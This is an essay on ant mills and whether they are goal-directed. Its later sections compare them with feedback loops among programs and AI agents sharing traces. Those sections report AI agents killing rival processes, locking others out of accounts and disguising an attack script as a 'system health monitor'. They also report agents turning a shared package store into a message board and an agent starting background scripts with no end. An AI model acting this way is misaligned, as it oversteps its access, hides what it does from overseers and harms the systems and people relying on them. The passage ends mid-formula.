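In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. In later accounts by Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, a trait's selected function is the effect that explains why natural selection kept the trait. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive, so pumping is its function.

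By this standard, army ants follow trails in order to reach prey and the nest. Circling is a side effect, just as the heart's thump is a side effect of pumping blood. This is an inference from what trails do for colonies today, and it would need revising if someone found that mills had helped colonies survive.

A trait can have a function that it rarely performs. Millikan's example is sperm, which swim in order to reach an egg, though nearly all fail. So the function of trail following doesn't depend on how many ants die in mills.

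The antennae, glands and steering of ants in a mill all work as usual, but the trail no longer leads anywhere. Similarly, a healthy eye can't see in a dark room.

A behavior's goal can also differ from its function. Okasha discusses another of Wright's examples, in which some freshwater plankton move up and down each day and keep the light around them roughly constant. Wright took constant light to be the goal of the behavior and a steady oxygen supply to be its function. Okasha thinks the function is more likely to be avoiding predators. An experimenter could presumably use a lamp to lure the plankton to a depth full of predators. The plankton would then achieve their goal, but the behavior would fail to perform its function, much as milling ants stay on a trail that takes them nowhere.

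Turning toward the scent keeps an ant on the trail, and staying on the trail takes it to the nest. If reaching the nest helped earlier ants, then so did staying on the trail, so either effect could count as the function of turning. Okasha regards the choice between such effects as partly a matter of convention. The choice usually makes no difference, because an ant that stays on the trail also reaches the nest. In a mill, however, the ant performs the function perfectly if it is to stay on the trail and fails if it is to reach the nest, though circling isn't the function in either case.

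### Is the circle itself goal-directed?

On other accounts, whether a system has a goal depends on its current behavior, regardless of its history. It is harder to deny that a mill has a goal on these accounts, because Beebe's mill re-formed after an hour of heavy rain.

Rosenblueth and colleagues would probably have compared a mill to a clock. A clock's movement is orderly, but they didn't consider it purposeful because it doesn't move toward a final condition. A mill depends on positive feedback, which they distinguished from negative feedback. Positive feedback adds to a signal without correcting it.

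The scent on a loop nevertheless returns to a steady level after a disturbance. If the number of ants and their speed stay the same, the difference between the current amount of scent $C$ and the steady amount $C^*$ shrinks as

$$C(t)-C^*=\left(C(0)-C^*\right)e^{-kt}$$

where $k$ is the rate of decay. Suppose again that scent lasts ten minutes on average. If a shower removes half of it, the ants make up 90 percent of the loss in about 23 minutes.

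No ant needs to detect the loss for the scent to recover. The ants add scent at the same rate as before, and less evaporates because there is less on the ground. Nothing compares the scent with $C^*$ and acts on the difference, so the recovery doesn't make the circle purposeful by Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition.

#### The marble in the bowl

The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed two tests, plasticity and persistence, that a mill comes closer to passing. A system is plastic if it can reach a state by different paths or from different starting positions, and persistent if, within limits, it adjusts to disturbances that threaten that state. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates both with a mammal's blood, which stays about 90 percent water because the kidneys remove water, the muscles release it, and both change their rates when the level drifts.

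Mills have formed among captive ants and among the survivors of a wrecked colony, which suggests some plasticity. Beebe's mill persisted through the rain. It later broke up when one exhausted ant strayed, but Nagel's test does not require persistence through every disturbance.

This test is too broad, because marbles and pendulums also pass it and hardly anyone thinks they have goals. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any side, and it rolls back if someone pushes it. A pendulum without friction is even more like a mill, because its stable state is a repeated movement rather than rest.

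Nagel tried to exclude them by requiring the variables that govern a system to be independent of one another. Bedau goes through several versions of this condition and finds counterexamples:

- **Two independent variables.** A pendulum on a rubber band meets this condition, because gravity acts on the weight while the temperature changes the band's length.
- **Two independent restoring forces.** A steel weight swinging above a magnet meets this one, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back.
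- **Two restoring forces that work together.** This excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood separately.

A mill is like the magnetic pendulum. Scent and contact can each bring a straying ant back to the loop, but the two together don't give the mill a goal.

Bedau concludes that no amount of complexity will solve the problem, and that marbles and pendulums lack value. A system's behavior is goal-directed only if it is good for something that has interests of its own. If an animal had a marble-and-bowl organ that helped it balance, the marble's movements would be part of a goal-directed system. A bathtub whirlpool needs a constant flow of water, but the water isn't good for it because a whirlpool has no interests. The same is true of a mill and its supply of ants.

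A marble in a bowl can be used to check whether a surface is stable, and Bedau counts a marble used this way as part of a goal-directed system that includes the person using it. By the same reasoning, the laboratory mills that Franks, Gomez and colleagues used to measure running speed could serve a goal, though the goal would be the researchers'.

Value may be too strict a requirement. A moth that flies into a candle seems to be heading for the flame, even though this does it no good. Bedau could answer that flying toward light usually helps moths, but then the flight's goal, like a selected function, would depend on what the behavior normally does.

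In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama explain goals in terms of self-maintenance rather than evolutionary history. They treat goals as temporary attractors, states toward which behavior tends, that are connected to keeping an organism's activity going. A mill is an attractor, and its ants renew the scent that keeps them circling. But the circling wears out the ants it depends on and does nothing to replace them, so a mill is a poor example of self-maintenance.

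#### Could a mill have a very slight goal?

Daniel McShea's field theory gives a different explanation of persistence and plasticity. In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) argue that goal-directed things move within a larger field that steers them from outside. A homing torpedo follows the sound field around a ship, and a moth circles within the light from a bulb. Objects of similar size that push one another, such as billiard balls, don't guide each other in this way.

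An ant on a trail fits the theory well, with the scent as its field. It is less clear what field would steer the circle. The ants push and touch one another like colliding billiard balls, and nothing larger than the loop guides them back into a loop. But Babcock and McShea count the wall of a balloon as a field for the gas inside, so the walls of a laboratory arena might also qualify. A laboratory mill would then be more goal-directed than one on open ground, although the ants behave the same way in both.

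Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, accepts that even a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, but "just barely". On this view, goal-directedness comes in degrees, depending on how far something can depart from its course and still return. A falling rock has almost none, and a developing embryo has a lot. A mill would fall near the low end, since it recovered from rain but not from one straying ant.

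Babcock also gives a reason why explaining a mill with simple rules isn't enough to show that it has no goal. If scientists discovered a law that predicted a bacterium's search for food almost perfectly, the bacterium would seem less mysterious, but its behavior would be the same.

On this view, almost every process counts as goal-directed, and Nagel objected that the term then no longer distinguishes anything. Whether or not he is right, the evidence so far suggests that the mill is more like the marble than the torpedo.

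A mill's lack of an endpoint also doesn't settle whether it has a goal. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a goal-directed process stops when it reaches its end, as a salmon's journey does at its home stream. But the body never finishes regulating the water in its blood. *Evolving systems and directionality* (Levesley, McShea and Babcock, 2025) divides directional evolution into terminal and perpetual kinds, and some perpetual processes still have a target. Endless circling could in principle be a goal, so the question is whether anything in the mill works to keep the ants circling.

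### Do the ants repair circles or only trails?

One recovery after rain isn't enough to show whether a mill has a goal. Beebe's ants may have gone back to a path that still held some scent, as they would have on a trail of any shape. An experiment would need to test whether the closed shape itself affects recovery.

One test would be to replace a short section of the loop with clean paper and time how long the ants take to restore steady traffic across the gap. The experimenter would then repeat this on a straight trail with equally strong scent and the same number of ants arriving each minute. The ants on both trails should be cut off from their colony, because ants on a raid may have a preferred direction that helps them cross. If the ants repair both equally fast, they are simply repairing a trail, whatever its shape. If they repair the loop faster, something about the loop would need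 explaining.

A second test would use a fork whose branches have the same width, angle and scent, but one leads back into the loop and the other to a dead end. If the ants' rules depend only on nearby scent and contact, they should choose each branch about half the time. Only the first ant's choice in each trial should count, because that ant marks the branch for those that follow. In 100 trials with fresh paper and new ants, a split of 61 to 39 or wider would happen by chance less than one time in twenty.

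The experimenter could also wipe away all the scent, scatter the ants and see whether they form a new mill. Lee and McShea's measures require many runs from different starting points, and this experiment would also need a comparison group of ants that had never milled. If both groups form new mills equally often, the ants' surroundings and ordinary habits are enough to explain why the circle returns. A marble also returns to the bottom of a bowl each time someone moves it, without having a goal.

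### Does it help to say that the circle wants to turn?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett takes a more practical approach, the intentional stance, in which an observer predicts what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Dennett judges such a description by whether it is useful. Okasha explains that for Dennett there is no sharp line between really having these mental states and behaving as if one had them.

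Beebe attributed a belief to his ants, writing that they "fully believed that they were on their way to a new home". This fits the eggs, larvae and food they carried, which a rule for following trails doesn't explain. But we might also expect an animal that wanted a new home to search elsewhere after passing its old one many times. The trail rule correctly predicts that the ants would keep walking.

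It is less useful to describe the circle as having a goal. If it had the goal of continuing to turn, we would expect something to counteract damage. For example, ants might bring strays back or mark the weakest stretch more heavily. But when an ant strayed from Beebe's thin column, the ants behind followed it off the loop. Deneubourg and colleagues' simulated ants do stop adding scent where there is already plenty, but they would do this on any trail, not just a circle.

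The rules for following scent and avoiding other ants predict much more, including that traffic becomes one-way and that a stray ant can redirect a faint trail. Adding a desire to turn yields no further confirmed predictions. That could change if the gap or fork experiment showed that ants favor closed loops.

Okasha describes how observers mistakenly credited *Portia* spiders with planning. The spiders scan their surroundings and take detours toward their prey, even when a detour puts the prey out of sight. Experiments showed that they decide which way to move from moment to moment, according to whether horizontal lines are in view.

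The psychologist Anthony Dickinson uses a stricter test to separate goal-directed actions from habits. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, the action is a habit. An equivalent test for army ants would be to make one kind of prey repellent and see whether ants that had encountered it still followed the trail to more of it. Nobody could run this test on a mill, because a mill has no reward to make unattractive.

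### Is circling the purpose of a mill?

The British management consultant Stafford Beer coined the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. According to Wikipedia's *The purpose of a system is what it does*, people mostly use it to counter the idea that a system's purpose can be inferred from the intentions of those who design or run it. Beer saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something "it constantly fails to do".

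*The purpose of a system is what it does* recounts how Beer applied the maxim to railways. He concluded that the railway network's purpose was to discourage him from traveling by rail, and that the diesel train's purpose was to stop him working or smoking on the way. The joke's serious point is that a railway's managers can't answer complaints about its service by describing what they meant it to do.

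The maxim also helps in thinking about ants. Someone who saw Beebe's column at the laboratory steps might have said that its purpose was to take the colony to a new home. By the second morning, that would have described what army ant columns usually do rather than what this one was doing.

Taken literally, however, the maxim implies that a mill's purpose is to circle. *POSIWID stands for Purpose Of System Is What It Does* (2022) accepts this kind of reading, in which what a system does "is, by definition, its purpose". But a mill also exhausts ants, scatters larvae and wears a path in the leaves, so these would be its purposes too. Nothing could then fail at its purpose, and a thermostat stuck at 35 degrees would be working perfectly. Bedau raises a similar problem for Nagel's tests, which would count a faulty system as directed toward whatever wrong state it settled in.

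One reply is that a system's purpose depends on where an observer draws its boundary. According to a column in Quality Digest, observers choose a system's parts and boundaries and assign its purpose. If the system is one mill over one day, it only circles, but if it is a colony over a year, its trails bring in food nearly every day, and "feeding the colony" describes what they do much better. The word "constantly" in Beer's remark supports the longer view, because trail following doesn't constantly fail.

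This reply avoids the absurd result, but it also means the maxim can't establish a mill's purpose, because the observer has already chosen a purpose by drawing the boundary. Bedau objects to making goals depend on human interests in this way. People can care whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl without giving the marble a goal, and undiscovered organisms presumably have goals that interest nobody. Beer's maxim works best as a warning against trusting stated intentions, and a mill has no designer whose intentions anyone could mistake for its purpose.

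### What "decoupled from any goal" can mean

Each ant in a mill is still steering toward the middle of the trail, so milling is not entirely without a goal. But the circling no longer leads to the results that made trail following useful.

A behavior is coupled to a result if changing the result changes the behavior. Traffic on a trail to a dead grasshopper is coupled to the food, and so is traffic on an army ant raid, though more loosely. In a mill, the ants renew the scent whether or not they get any closer to food or a nest. Beebe's ants kept circling even though many already had food in their jaws and they passed within a few feet of their old nest site on every lap.

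This separation can be temporary. If a raid column crossed the loop, it could lead the ants to a nest without any of them gaining a new goal.

Circling does tire the ants, and this can eventually end a mill, as it did Beebe's. But their tiredness depended on how far they had walked, not on whether they were getting closer to a nest. Ants carrying a colony safely to a distant nest would have tired in the same way.

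## Have AI agents that share traces fallen into such loops?

In April 2011, two booksellers' programs pushed the price of a biology book on Amazon above $23 million. Each program set its seller's price by multiplying the other seller's posted price. The posted prices were traces, like the scent on an ant trail, and the programs seem to have responded to nothing else.

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how the case was discovered. A member of Eisen's laboratory in Berkeley wanted a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print. Amazon listed fifteen used copies starting at about $36 and two new ones starting at $1.7 million. Eisen kept checking the page and worked out the rule that set each new copy's price.

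Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. If $p_n$ is bordeebook's price after $n$ days, then

$$p_{n+1}=1.270589\times 0.9983\times p_n\approx 1.2684\,p_n$$

Both prices therefore rose by about 27 percent a day and doubled roughly every three days.

With any two multipliers $a$ and $b$, the price after $n$ rounds is

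$$p_n=p_0\,(ab)^n$$

The price grows without limit if the product $ab$ is above 1, shrinks toward zero if it is below 1, and stays constant if it is exactly 1. Because profnath undercut bordeebook by only 0.17 percent, any markup by bordeebook of more than about 0.17 percent would have sent both prices upward. Neither rule considered the book's cost or what a buyer would pay, so nothing in the rules could stop the rise.

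Eisen's figures fit the formula closely. Early on, he saw bordeebook's price at 3,536,675.57 dollars, and applying the formula for eight rounds from there gives a price within 50 dollars of the 18 April peak. From a starting price of around 135 dollars, the climb to the peak would have taken about 51 days.

Each rule made sense for the seller who used it. The first kept profnath's copy the cheapest by a few cents in every ten dollars. Eisen suspects that bordeebook didn't own a copy and needed a price well above profnath's because it would have had to buy one to fill an order. On 19 April, profnath's price fell to 106.23 dollars, presumably because someone had noticed. Bordeebook's price then fell to 134.97 dollars, still set by the same multiplier.

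AI agents can also coordinate through posted prices. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) reports on pricing experiments by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Agents that could message each other privately agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the experimenters removed the private channel, the agents matched each other's public listings to the penny. Exact matching is the same as multiplying the other seller's price by 1, so prices hold steady instead of spiraling. Matching also helps the sellers make a profit, whereas circling doesn't benefit ants.

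The sellers' programs formed a loop through a shared trace, because each responded to what the other had left on a public page. AI agents can also get into a loop by answering each other's direct messages. A single program can repeat itself too, if its code has no reliable way to end. All three look like software that won't stop, but we can tell them apart by asking whether the activity would end if the participants could no longer see the trace, if they could no longer message each other, or only if someone changed the program.

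### Programs that undo each other's work

In January 2026, two automated scripts repeatedly added and removed the same label in the public repository of gemini-cli, a command-line tool for using Google's Gemini models. The label marked a problem report as needing attention. According to a commenter who had looked up the fix, in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, one script added the label automatically and the other removed it because it wrongly classified the account adding it as lacking permission. Once the label was gone, the report qualified for it again.

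Both the label and its absence were shared traces. The book price climbed, but the label alternated between the same two states, which is closer to a closed path.

There were probably about 1,150 rounds, not the 4,600 that one commenter described. The larger figure seems to come from a notice on the page that 4,609 further entries were hidden, and a full round probably left four entries, because a comment accompanied each change to the label. Other commenters pointed out that the replies were always the same two texts, which a simple script could post without a language model. Despite the account's name, this was probably not an argument between AI agents. The evidence is a forum discussion, though several commenters were looking at the page itself.

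Language models came into conflict on a shared computer in one of the experiments behind Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). According to TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, three Claude agents each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language (Go, Rust or TypeScript) on one virtual machine, and none knew at first that the others existed.

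The agents concluded that their rivals were interfering on purpose. They killed each other's processes, locked each other out of accounts and wrote scripts to repeat the attacks. One agent, running on the model Opus 4.8, disguised such a script as a "system health monitor". Another, running on Mythos Preview, considered locking its rivals out to avoid "an infinite deploy war that makes prod [the live system] unusable".

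This was largely a loop through shared traces. An agent that found its process dead or its account locked responded by changing the machine again, and the others then ran into that change. Nobody had told the agents to attack each other, though the experimenters had made conflict likely, because the three versions of the program could not all take over the same system.

In some runs, agents broke the loop themselves, using the same shared machine on which they had fought. According to Machine, they removed their malicious code, apologized in text files and in the notes attached to code changes, and asked for a human to step in.

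Agents that share a resource can also coordinate badly without falling into a loop. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) built four settings in which simulated users shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. The groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some teams stalled as they grew, which is almost the opposite of an ant mill, where the ants keep moving.

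### A conversation that lasted nine days

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that two AI agents, Ash and Flux, exchanged messages on the chat service Discord for at least nine days. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat services, files and scheduled tasks.

The idea for the experiment came from a false alarm. Agents had seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and the owner panicked and shut Flux down. It then turned out that a user had been getting the agents to write more every few messages, so the conversation depended on that user and was not an infinite loop.

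The researchers then tried to cause a real loop in four ways. Each time, someone other than Ash's owner gave the instructions.

The first attempt failed. Ash was asked to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, and it waited about three minutes and declared the files stable. In the next attempt, Ash had to write the time of its last check into a file and watch whether that file became out of date, so every check would change the thing it was checking. Ash didn't loop. It started two background scripts with no stopping condition, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported that the setup was complete.

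Each of the two scripts kept running because of its own endless loop, not because of the file they shared, and would probably have continued if the other had stopped. This is faulty control flow in programs that an AI agent wrote.

In the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with this supposed twin. Ash recognized the mistake but didn't intervene. After about six minutes, Flux worked out what had happened and ended the exchange. Flux was a little like an ant coming across its own trail, because it was responding to traces it had left in the channel.

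The nine-day conversation was the fourth attempt. The researchers told Ash and Flux that whenever one posted a message, the other should reply with its thoughts and a follow-up question. They started them off with a question about how agents coordinate. By the time the researchers wrote the paper, the conversation had used about 60,000 tokens, the pieces of text that language models process. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so the agents wrote at most about 5,000 words a day.

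The conversation kept going because the instructions required the agents to answer every message and to include a question in every reply. They could stop only by disobeying. In the false alarm, a user prompted the agents every few messages. Shapira and colleagues describe no such prompting here, but the original request had no end point. The experiment therefore shows that agents will follow such a request for days, but not that two agents left to talk freely would get stuck.

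Without being asked, Ash and Flux also designed a protocol for coordinating with each other and saved it as a skill, a set of instructions that an agent can reuse. Flux, also unprompted, scheduled a task to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. Shapira and colleagues describe this as the agents working toward new goals. The protocol may or may not have been useful, but the conversation moved from one subject to another, whereas ants in a mill keep circling the same path.

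The relay between Ash and Flux was a loop through direct messages, because they were answering messages meant for each other. Discord keeps old messages, so one could call the channel a shared trace, but the relay would have ended if they had been unable to send new ones, however much old text remained in the channel.

### Missing limits in a program's own code

Some AI agents could run forever because of how people programmed them. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this an infinite agentic loop. They define it as a failure in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers costly actions, or keeps adding to stored data, with no effective limit. The actions might be language model calls, tool calls or handoffs to another agent.

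AI agents normally repeat steps, and their programs usually have a way to stop, such as ending the loop when the model no longer asks to use tools. But Hou and colleagues don't count this as an effective limit, because it depends on what the model writes. A maximum of ten attempts would count if it covered the whole repeated path. A cap on one agent's turns does little if another part of the program keeps restarting that agent.

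To find such loops, the researchers collected 6,549 Python projects built with eight common agent frameworks and wrote a program that examines code without running it. The program turned each project into a graph of its steps, looked for cycles, and checked whether each cycle contained costly actions or growing data and whether a limit applied to it.

The researchers' program found 340 possible loops in 264 projects. A language model narrowed these down to 74, and two of the researchers examined those by hand. They confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects, or about 0.7 percent of all the projects searched. This is probably an underestimate, because a check against other methods found seven loops that the program had missed.

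| What repeats without an effective limit | Confirmed loops |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected result | 17 |
| Requests to use tools | 16 |
| Chat between several agents | 14 |
| A cycle in a planned workflow | 9 |
| Messages that start the process again | 7 |
| An agent that restarts, delegates to or evaluates another | 5 |

All 68 lacked a strong limit. In 28, a tool's result could trigger another attempt, and in 26, the program ended only if the model's output met some condition; some had both problems. In 19, the stored messages or other data also grew with each round.

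One example is a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty answer, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tries again. The first retry would usually work, but if the model kept returning nothing, the program would keep retrying, sending a longer conversation each time.

These findings are flaws in code, not records of runaway programs. A loop that could continue forever might nearly always end after one or two rounds. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a report of an actual failure, in which a user of the PraisonAI framework found that tasks kept repeating, the step meant to combine their results never ran, and the process never finished.

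The 14 chats are potential loops through direct messages, and most of the other 54 are faulty control flow within a single program. This kind of search is poorly suited to finding anything like an ant mill, because Hou and colleagues looked for loops visible in a project's code and excluded cases where a system makes no progress for reasons the code can't reveal. Each bookseller's program needed only to read a price, multiply it and stop until the next day. Someone examining either program alone might have found no endless loop, because the loop ran through Amazon's website.

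### Search queries that became web pages

AI agents have also left lasting traces on the public web by accident. BrowseComp is a test in which agents search the web for hard-to-find facts. Anthropic noticed that some shopping sites automatically turn a search query into a permanent page, even if they sell nothing that matches. One such query asked for the date of an anonymous eighth-grader's first blog post, about having an anxiety attack while watching *The Ring*. The site made a page with the query in its address. Search engines can list the page, and later agents may come across it.

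*Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents?*, a post that quotes Anthropic's account, compares these pages to ant trails. Each agent changes the web by searching it, and the post argues that later agents detect the changes and adjust. It also suggests the pages could become meeting points, because agents working on the same question are likely to run similar searches.

The buildup of pages is much better documented than any effect on what agents do. According to the post itself, Anthropic's account isn't detailed enough to establish whether agents that saw the pages converged on the same searches any faster. An agent that sees an old query might ignore it or take it as a sign of a test.

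Many similar queries wouldn't prove that the old pages influenced the agents, because agents with the same question might produce such queries without seeing those pages, particularly if they run on the same model. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026), a reconstruction of how AI agents coordinated on a public wiki, raises this possibility for its own case, since copies of one model may appear to coordinate just because they tend to act alike. A better test would give the same questions to two groups of agents, hide the old pages from one group, and compare their searches.

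The BrowseComp pages are shared traces that accumulate, but no loop has been demonstrated so far. Even if the pages influenced later agents, a loop would also require an agent to repeat or extend a search because it had found an earlier one, and so leave a trace that drew in others. Repeating a query exactly might only lead to a page that already exists, whereas every ant on a trail adds scent.

Elsewhere, agents clearly did use each other's traces. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which agents in separate OpenAI test environments noticed files that other agents had fetched through a shared store of software packages. They then turned part of the store into a message board and used it to organize. The paper also describes an experiment in which four agents shared a storage space. Two of them each held half of a calculation,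 and nobody told them that other agents existed. The paper concludes that agents can coordinate through shared storage without being told to collaborate.

On the wiki, agents used marks such as "G4-STATE", and different marks led to different next steps. Theraulaz and Bonabeau call this qualitative stigmergy. Ant trails are quantitative, because more scent makes ants more likely to follow. A mark that indicates the next step doesn't need to get stronger, so it lacks the feedback that builds up a trail, although agents could still loop if each of two marks led them to leave the other. The agents in both incidents used the traces to get something done. These cases show that AI agents can coordinate through stigmergy, but they don't show agents getting stuck in loops because of it.

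### Agents that read their own notes

In AI Village, a long-running public project by AI Digest, language-model agents work together on open-ended tasks. A model doesn't learn from what it does there. Its only record of its earlier work is the text currently in view and the notes it has stored, so a mistake in the notes can affect what it does for weeks.

Several loops in AI Village were short or had ordinary causes. AI Digest reports that the agent Gemini 2.5 Pro posted the same message about waiting for GPT-5 eleven times in 17 minutes. Another agent, Claude Opus 4.1, asked Gemini what it could do instead of waiting, and Gemini stopped. Only one agent was repeating itself, so this counts as faulty control flow, although the earlier messages may have made the next one more likely.

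Agents on a project to reduce poverty spent their whole final day trying to correct two misplaced spaces in a file. Login failures and interface faults kept them from uploading the correction. This account comes from a summary on AI Digest that was written by another model and carries a warning about possible errors. If it is right, the agents kept trying because of these obstacles, not because of any trace they had left.

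Agents can also repeat themselves because a trace is missing. *The Best Lack All Conviction* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 replied a second time to some comments on its blog because it didn't realize it had already answered them. Marking those comments as answered would have prevented this. An army ant on its tenth lap is in a similar position if it has no sign that it has been there before.

#### A belief that lasted in memory

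In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an enemy was attacking it through its computer. When files failed to save, it reported a "Filesystem Write Revocation attack", though AI Digest thinks the cause was almost certainly an ordinary disk problem. It also wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto", which listed faults as proof of an intelligent adversary.

Stored notes could keep such a belief going. The agent would read in its notes that an adversary exists, interpret the next misplaced click or disk error as an attack, and record it as further evidence. The notes would grow without the agent learning anything new about its computer. Ants maintain a closed trail in a similar way, except that here a single agent leaves the traces for its own later sessions.

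That explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. The same model might mistake ordinary faults for attacks even without the notes, and it did seem to run into many real problems. An experimenter could start two copies in the same state, remove the notes about the adversary from one, and check whether that copy still reached the same conclusion.

Gemini's recovery somewhat supports the idea that notes matter. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes how the project's staff asked the other agents to help. Several agents suggested that there was no adversary and persuaded Gemini not to take down its firewall. After nine minutes, Gemini concluded that everything worked. The correction was in its memory by the end of the day and still there a week later.

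With the new notes, Gemini accepted the project's goals again but was no better at achieving them. It now blamed its failures on software bugs instead of an adversary, but most of them happened because it clicked in the wrong place.

Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* warns of a worse outcome, in which other agents pick up one agent's mistake, document it and base decisions on it. Such a loop would run through shared traces and might be harder to correct, because agents could cite each other's notes as evidence. In Gemini's case, the other agents didn't adopt its belief and could talk Gemini out of it.

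### How many of these cases resemble a mill?

A case closely resembles an ant mill if the participants respond to traces in a shared environment, each response leaves a trace that triggers another response, and the participants keep following their usual rules after those rules have stopped serving their purpose.

| Case | Classification | Did language models take part? | Is it like a mill? |
|---|---|---|---|
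| Book prices on Amazon | Loop through a shared trace | No | Yes |
| Label in the gemini-cli repository | Loop through a shared trace | Probably not | Yes |
| Conflict on Anthropic's shared computer | Loop through a shared trace | Yes | Partly |
| Flux replying to its own messages | Loop through its own trace in a shared channel | Yes | Partly, for six minutes |
| Gemini's notes about an adversary | Possible loop through its own stored notes | Yes | Possibly |
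| Ash and Flux's nine-day conversation | Loop through direct messages | Yes | No |
| Agent chats without a turn limit | Possible loops through direct messages | Yes, if run | No |
| Ash's two background scripts | Faulty control flow | Only in writing them | No |
| Other loops found by Hou and colleagues | Mostly faulty control flow | Yes, if run | No |
| Repeating tasks in PraisonAI | Faulty control flow | Yes | No |
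| Gemini's repeated waiting message | Faulty control flow in one agent | Yes | No |
| File correction that agents couldn't upload | Repeated attempts at a blocked step | Yes | No |
| BrowseComp pages | Shared traces, no loop shown | Yes | No |
| Message board and wiki | Shared traces, no loop shown | Yes | No |

Only the book prices and the label meet all three conditions, and both probably involved simple programs. The programs kept applying the same rules to traces that their own responses renewed, long after the result had become absurd.

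Of the cases involving several AI agents, the conflict on Anthropic's computer most resembles an ant mill. The agents interacted through a shared environment, and each attack gave the others a reason to respond. But they also changed tactics, hid what they were doing and sometimes agreed to stop, rather than simply following their usual rules. The nine-day conversation lasted much longer but resembles a mill less, because the agents were carrying out a request to keep talking.

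There is no well-documented case of a group of language-model agents circling as army ants do, but that isn't strong evidence that such loops are rare. People discovered the two clearest cases because they happened on public web pages, and a biologist came across one of them while trying to buy a book. Agents working through a company's private files could repeat the same work for days without anyone outside the company seeing it.

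## How far does the comparison hold, and what stops such loops?

Ants in a mill and AI agents in a loop both respond to traces left by others and leave more traces themselves. The main parts correspond as follows.

| Part | Ant mill | AI agents that share traces |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Scent on the ground | Files, stored notes, posted prices |
| Reinforcement | Passing ants add scent | Agents repeat or build on what they read |
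| Decay | Scent evaporates | Often none, unless someone sets an expiry date |
| Exit condition | None, though ants may tire or follow another trail | A finished task, a limit, or a person who stops the program |
| Running cost | The ants' energy and sometimes their lives | Computing costs and any harm from repeated actions |

The biggest difference is in what an AI agent can use to choose its next action. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the process with two equations:

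$$a_t=\pi\big(x_t,\,R(M_t,x_t),\,g_t\big),\qquad M_{t+1}=U(M_t,x_t,a_t,o_t,r_t)$$

At step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ based on its current input $x_t$, what it retrieves from its memory $M_t$, and its goals $g_t$. It then updates the memory with the input, the action, the result $o_t$ and any reward $r_t$. Because the agent's memory affects its actions, and its actions affect what it stores next, one bad entry can cause mistakes for many steps.

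An army ant in a mill seems to have only the scent and its neighbors to guide it, and no written task to check the trail against.

### Can an agent recognize a bad trace?

An ant can detect how strong a scent is, but a scent contains no claim for the ant to check, whereas an AI agent can read a note and reject it. In an experiment in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, for example, four agents shared one storage space, and two of them, working on different number sequences, both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term". One had stored 52 and later found 77 there. It noted that the stored value was wrong and submitted 52.

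That agent could reject the number because it had worked out the answer itself. The two agents that each held half of a calculation could not check each other's half. In one version, the experimenters put the missing value in the store beforehand, and all four models they tested retrieved it. Repeating this with a wrong value would show how far agents trust a trace they can't verify.

AI agents also respond to a trace only when they look at it, while an ant on a trail senses the scent almost constantly. When the experiment's instructions told agents to "check your workspace again before submitting", agents running on GPT-6 Astra read each other's entries in all 50 runs. Without that instruction, they did so in one run out of 50, because they looked at the store once at the start, when it was still empty.

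Unlike scent trails, files last even when nobody uses them, so a mistaken note could mislead an agent months after its author stopped working. But a note that nobody opens has no effect. According to Asterisk, agents in AI Village write guides and lists of lessons, don't reread them, and then learn the same lessons again. They repeat work because they ignore their earlier traces, not because they follow them as ants in a mill do.

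### Simple programs with traces but no memory

*Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Khushiyant, 2025) tested the effects of memory and traces separately. Its agents are simple programs, not language models, that move around a grid looking for food and avoiding hazards. Some can remember places, and some can leave and read traces that mark food, danger, other agents or explored ground. Memories and traces fade with time.

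In the main comparison, seven agents moved around a grid of 15 by 15 cells for 100 steps. Khushiyant ran each version 50 times.

| What the agents used | Average score | Food per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and traces | 1,654 | 110 |
| Memory only | 1,564 | 104 |
| Random movement | 1,117 | 74 |
| Neither memory nor traces | 927 | 62 |
| Traces only | 910 | 61 |

Agents with traces but no memory scored 18 percent lower than agents that moved at random. Khushiyant suggests that they misread the traces, for example by following old signals to food that was gone.

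The table doesn't support that explanation. Agents with neither memory nor traces did about as badly, so removing the traces didn't help. The cause was more likely something in the movement rules that both groups shared and the random movers lacked. Adding traces to memory raised the score by 6 percent, but the runs varied so much that this could easily be chance.

Traces did better in crowded conditions. Khushiyant's theory predicts a critical density of

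$$\rho_c=\frac{\mu}{\alpha\langle k\rangle}$$

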